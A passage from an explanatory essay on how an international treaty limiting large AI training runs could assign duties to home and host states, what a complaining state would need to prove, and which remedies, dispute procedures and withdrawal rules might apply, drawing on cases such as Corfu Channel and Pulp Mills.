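| Under its jurisdiction or control | The host must stop the run. The home state probably has to restrain the parent, but can dispute this. | The home state probably has to restrain the parent, but can dispute this. |
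| By its nationals anywhere | The home state must restrain the parent. The host must restrain the subsidiary, which is its national. | The home state must restrain the parent, but the subsidiary escapes unless the wording covers companies that nationals control. |
| As national activities that it must authorise and supervise | Both states must license and supervise the run, and both may be responsible for the breach itself. | The home state must license and supervise the parent's part, and may be responsible for the breach itself. |

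Territory is the clearest test, but it lets a home state avoid responsibility for training that its companies do abroad. "Jurisdiction or control" would be easy to negotiate because it is familiar from environmental treaties, but its meaning is least certain for training abroad, which is the case the treaty needs to cover. A clause on nationals would be clearer, provided it covers companies as well as individuals. The clause in the Chemical Weapons Convention covers only individuals.

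A better treaty would combine these duties. Each party could promise to prevent runs on its territory that exceed the limit, and to prevent its nationals and the companies they control from carrying out or directing such runs anywhere. It could also promise to authorise large runs in advance and supervise them until they end. The treaty would need to define "national activities" by who directs the run, so that a state couldn't avoid the duty by pointing to the address of the subsidiary or the data centre.

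Even this wording leaves open how strict the home state's responsibility should be. A duty to "ensure" would probably require only best efforts, as in the seabed opinion. If negotiators want the stricter rule that many lawyers find in the Outer Space Treaty, they should write that a state is responsible for the training run itself.

### What a complaining state would have to prove

Under a duty of effort, the complaining state must show that the run exceeded the limit and that the home state knew or should have known about it but failed to take reasonable steps. The host's inspectors and the provider's billing records could prove the size of the run. The best evidence of the home state's efforts would be in its regulator's files, which it does not want to hand over.

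The ICJ faced a similar problem in the *Corfu Channel* case (1949), after mines in Albanian waters damaged two British warships and killed 44 sailors. Britain couldn't show who had laid the mines. Because Albania had exclusive control of the area, the judges allowed Britain to rely more freely on inference, and they concluded that Albania must have known about the mines. A complaining state might similarly use a parent company's chip orders, payments and travelling engineers to argue that the home state must have known about the training, although a home state does not control a foreign data centre as Albania controlled its coast.

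Inference would be harder if a government helped to hide the run. Scher and Thiergart expect that a state trying to evade a limit might spread training over many small sites, each with perhaps 5,000 chips. No single site would need to look suspicious. A treaty could require the home state to produce its supervision records once another state had shown that an oversized run probably took place. If the home state refused, a court could presume that it had not supervised the developer.

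### What it could demand

Any member of the treaty should have the right to complain, even if the training run did not harm it. ITLOS cited the Commission's Article 48, under which a state may invoke a duty owed to a group of states to protect their common interest. The climate opinion goes further and treats the duty to prevent significant harm to the climate as owed to the whole international community, according to Gilbert + Tobin's *A landmark climate verdict*. A training treaty is closer to a disarmament treaty, in which one member's breach undermines every other member's reason to comply. Under the Commission's commentary, a breach of such a treaty makes every other member an injured state, with stronger rights to respond.

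While the run continues, the complaining state could demand that the home state end its failure and order the parent to stop. After the run, it could ask for restitution, which means restoring the earlier situation as far as possible, in this case by deleting the model and every saved copy. The home state could order the deletion, but inspectors would find it very hard to prove that nobody had kept a copy.

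Compensation would be difficult to get unless the model had already caused damage. The claimant would also have to link that damage to the home state's failure. In the Srebrenica case, the ICJ awarded no money for Serbia's failure to prevent the genocide, because Bosnia had not shown that Serbian action would have averted it. In *Pulp Mills*, Argentina received only a declaration that Uruguay had broken its duty to inform.

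A court cannot issue even a declaration unless both states have accepted its jurisdiction. The United States withdrew its general acceptance of the ICJ's jurisdiction in the 1980s, and the People's Republic of China has never given one. A treaty on AI training would therefore need its own disputes clause, with a power to order a halt to training within days.

The draft by Scher and colleagues would handle complaints quickly but not independently. A state accused of a breach has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. The executive council can then demand more monitoring, require the state to give up chips or call for sanctions. But the council takes such decisions by consensus, so the United States or China could apparently block a finding against itself. Each also has a veto in the UN Security Council.

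Other members could respond with countermeasures, which are otherwise unlawful acts meant to make a state comply, such as suspending a trade concession. Countermeasures must be proportionate and can't involve force, and a state must normally ask for compliance first. Members could also suspend the training treaty in response to a serious breach, but that would let their own developers exceed the limit and could destroy the treaty they were trying to enforce.

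Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, assumes that great powers would face only minor material penalties and would comply mainly to protect their reputations. If so, a clear duty still has some value, because it's easier to embarrass a government that has broken an explicit promise to control its companies abroad than one that can plausibly deny making one.

A home state could also leave the treaty. Scher and colleagues would require 12 months' notice, during which the departing state would have to remove or disable its large clusters. Finke recommends four months, based partly on how fast companies have built large data centres. Leaving would not excuse a breach committed before the notice period ended. If the parent in the common example started its 117-day run on the day the home state gave notice, the run would finish just before Finke's four months ended,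 and the home state would still be responsible for it.
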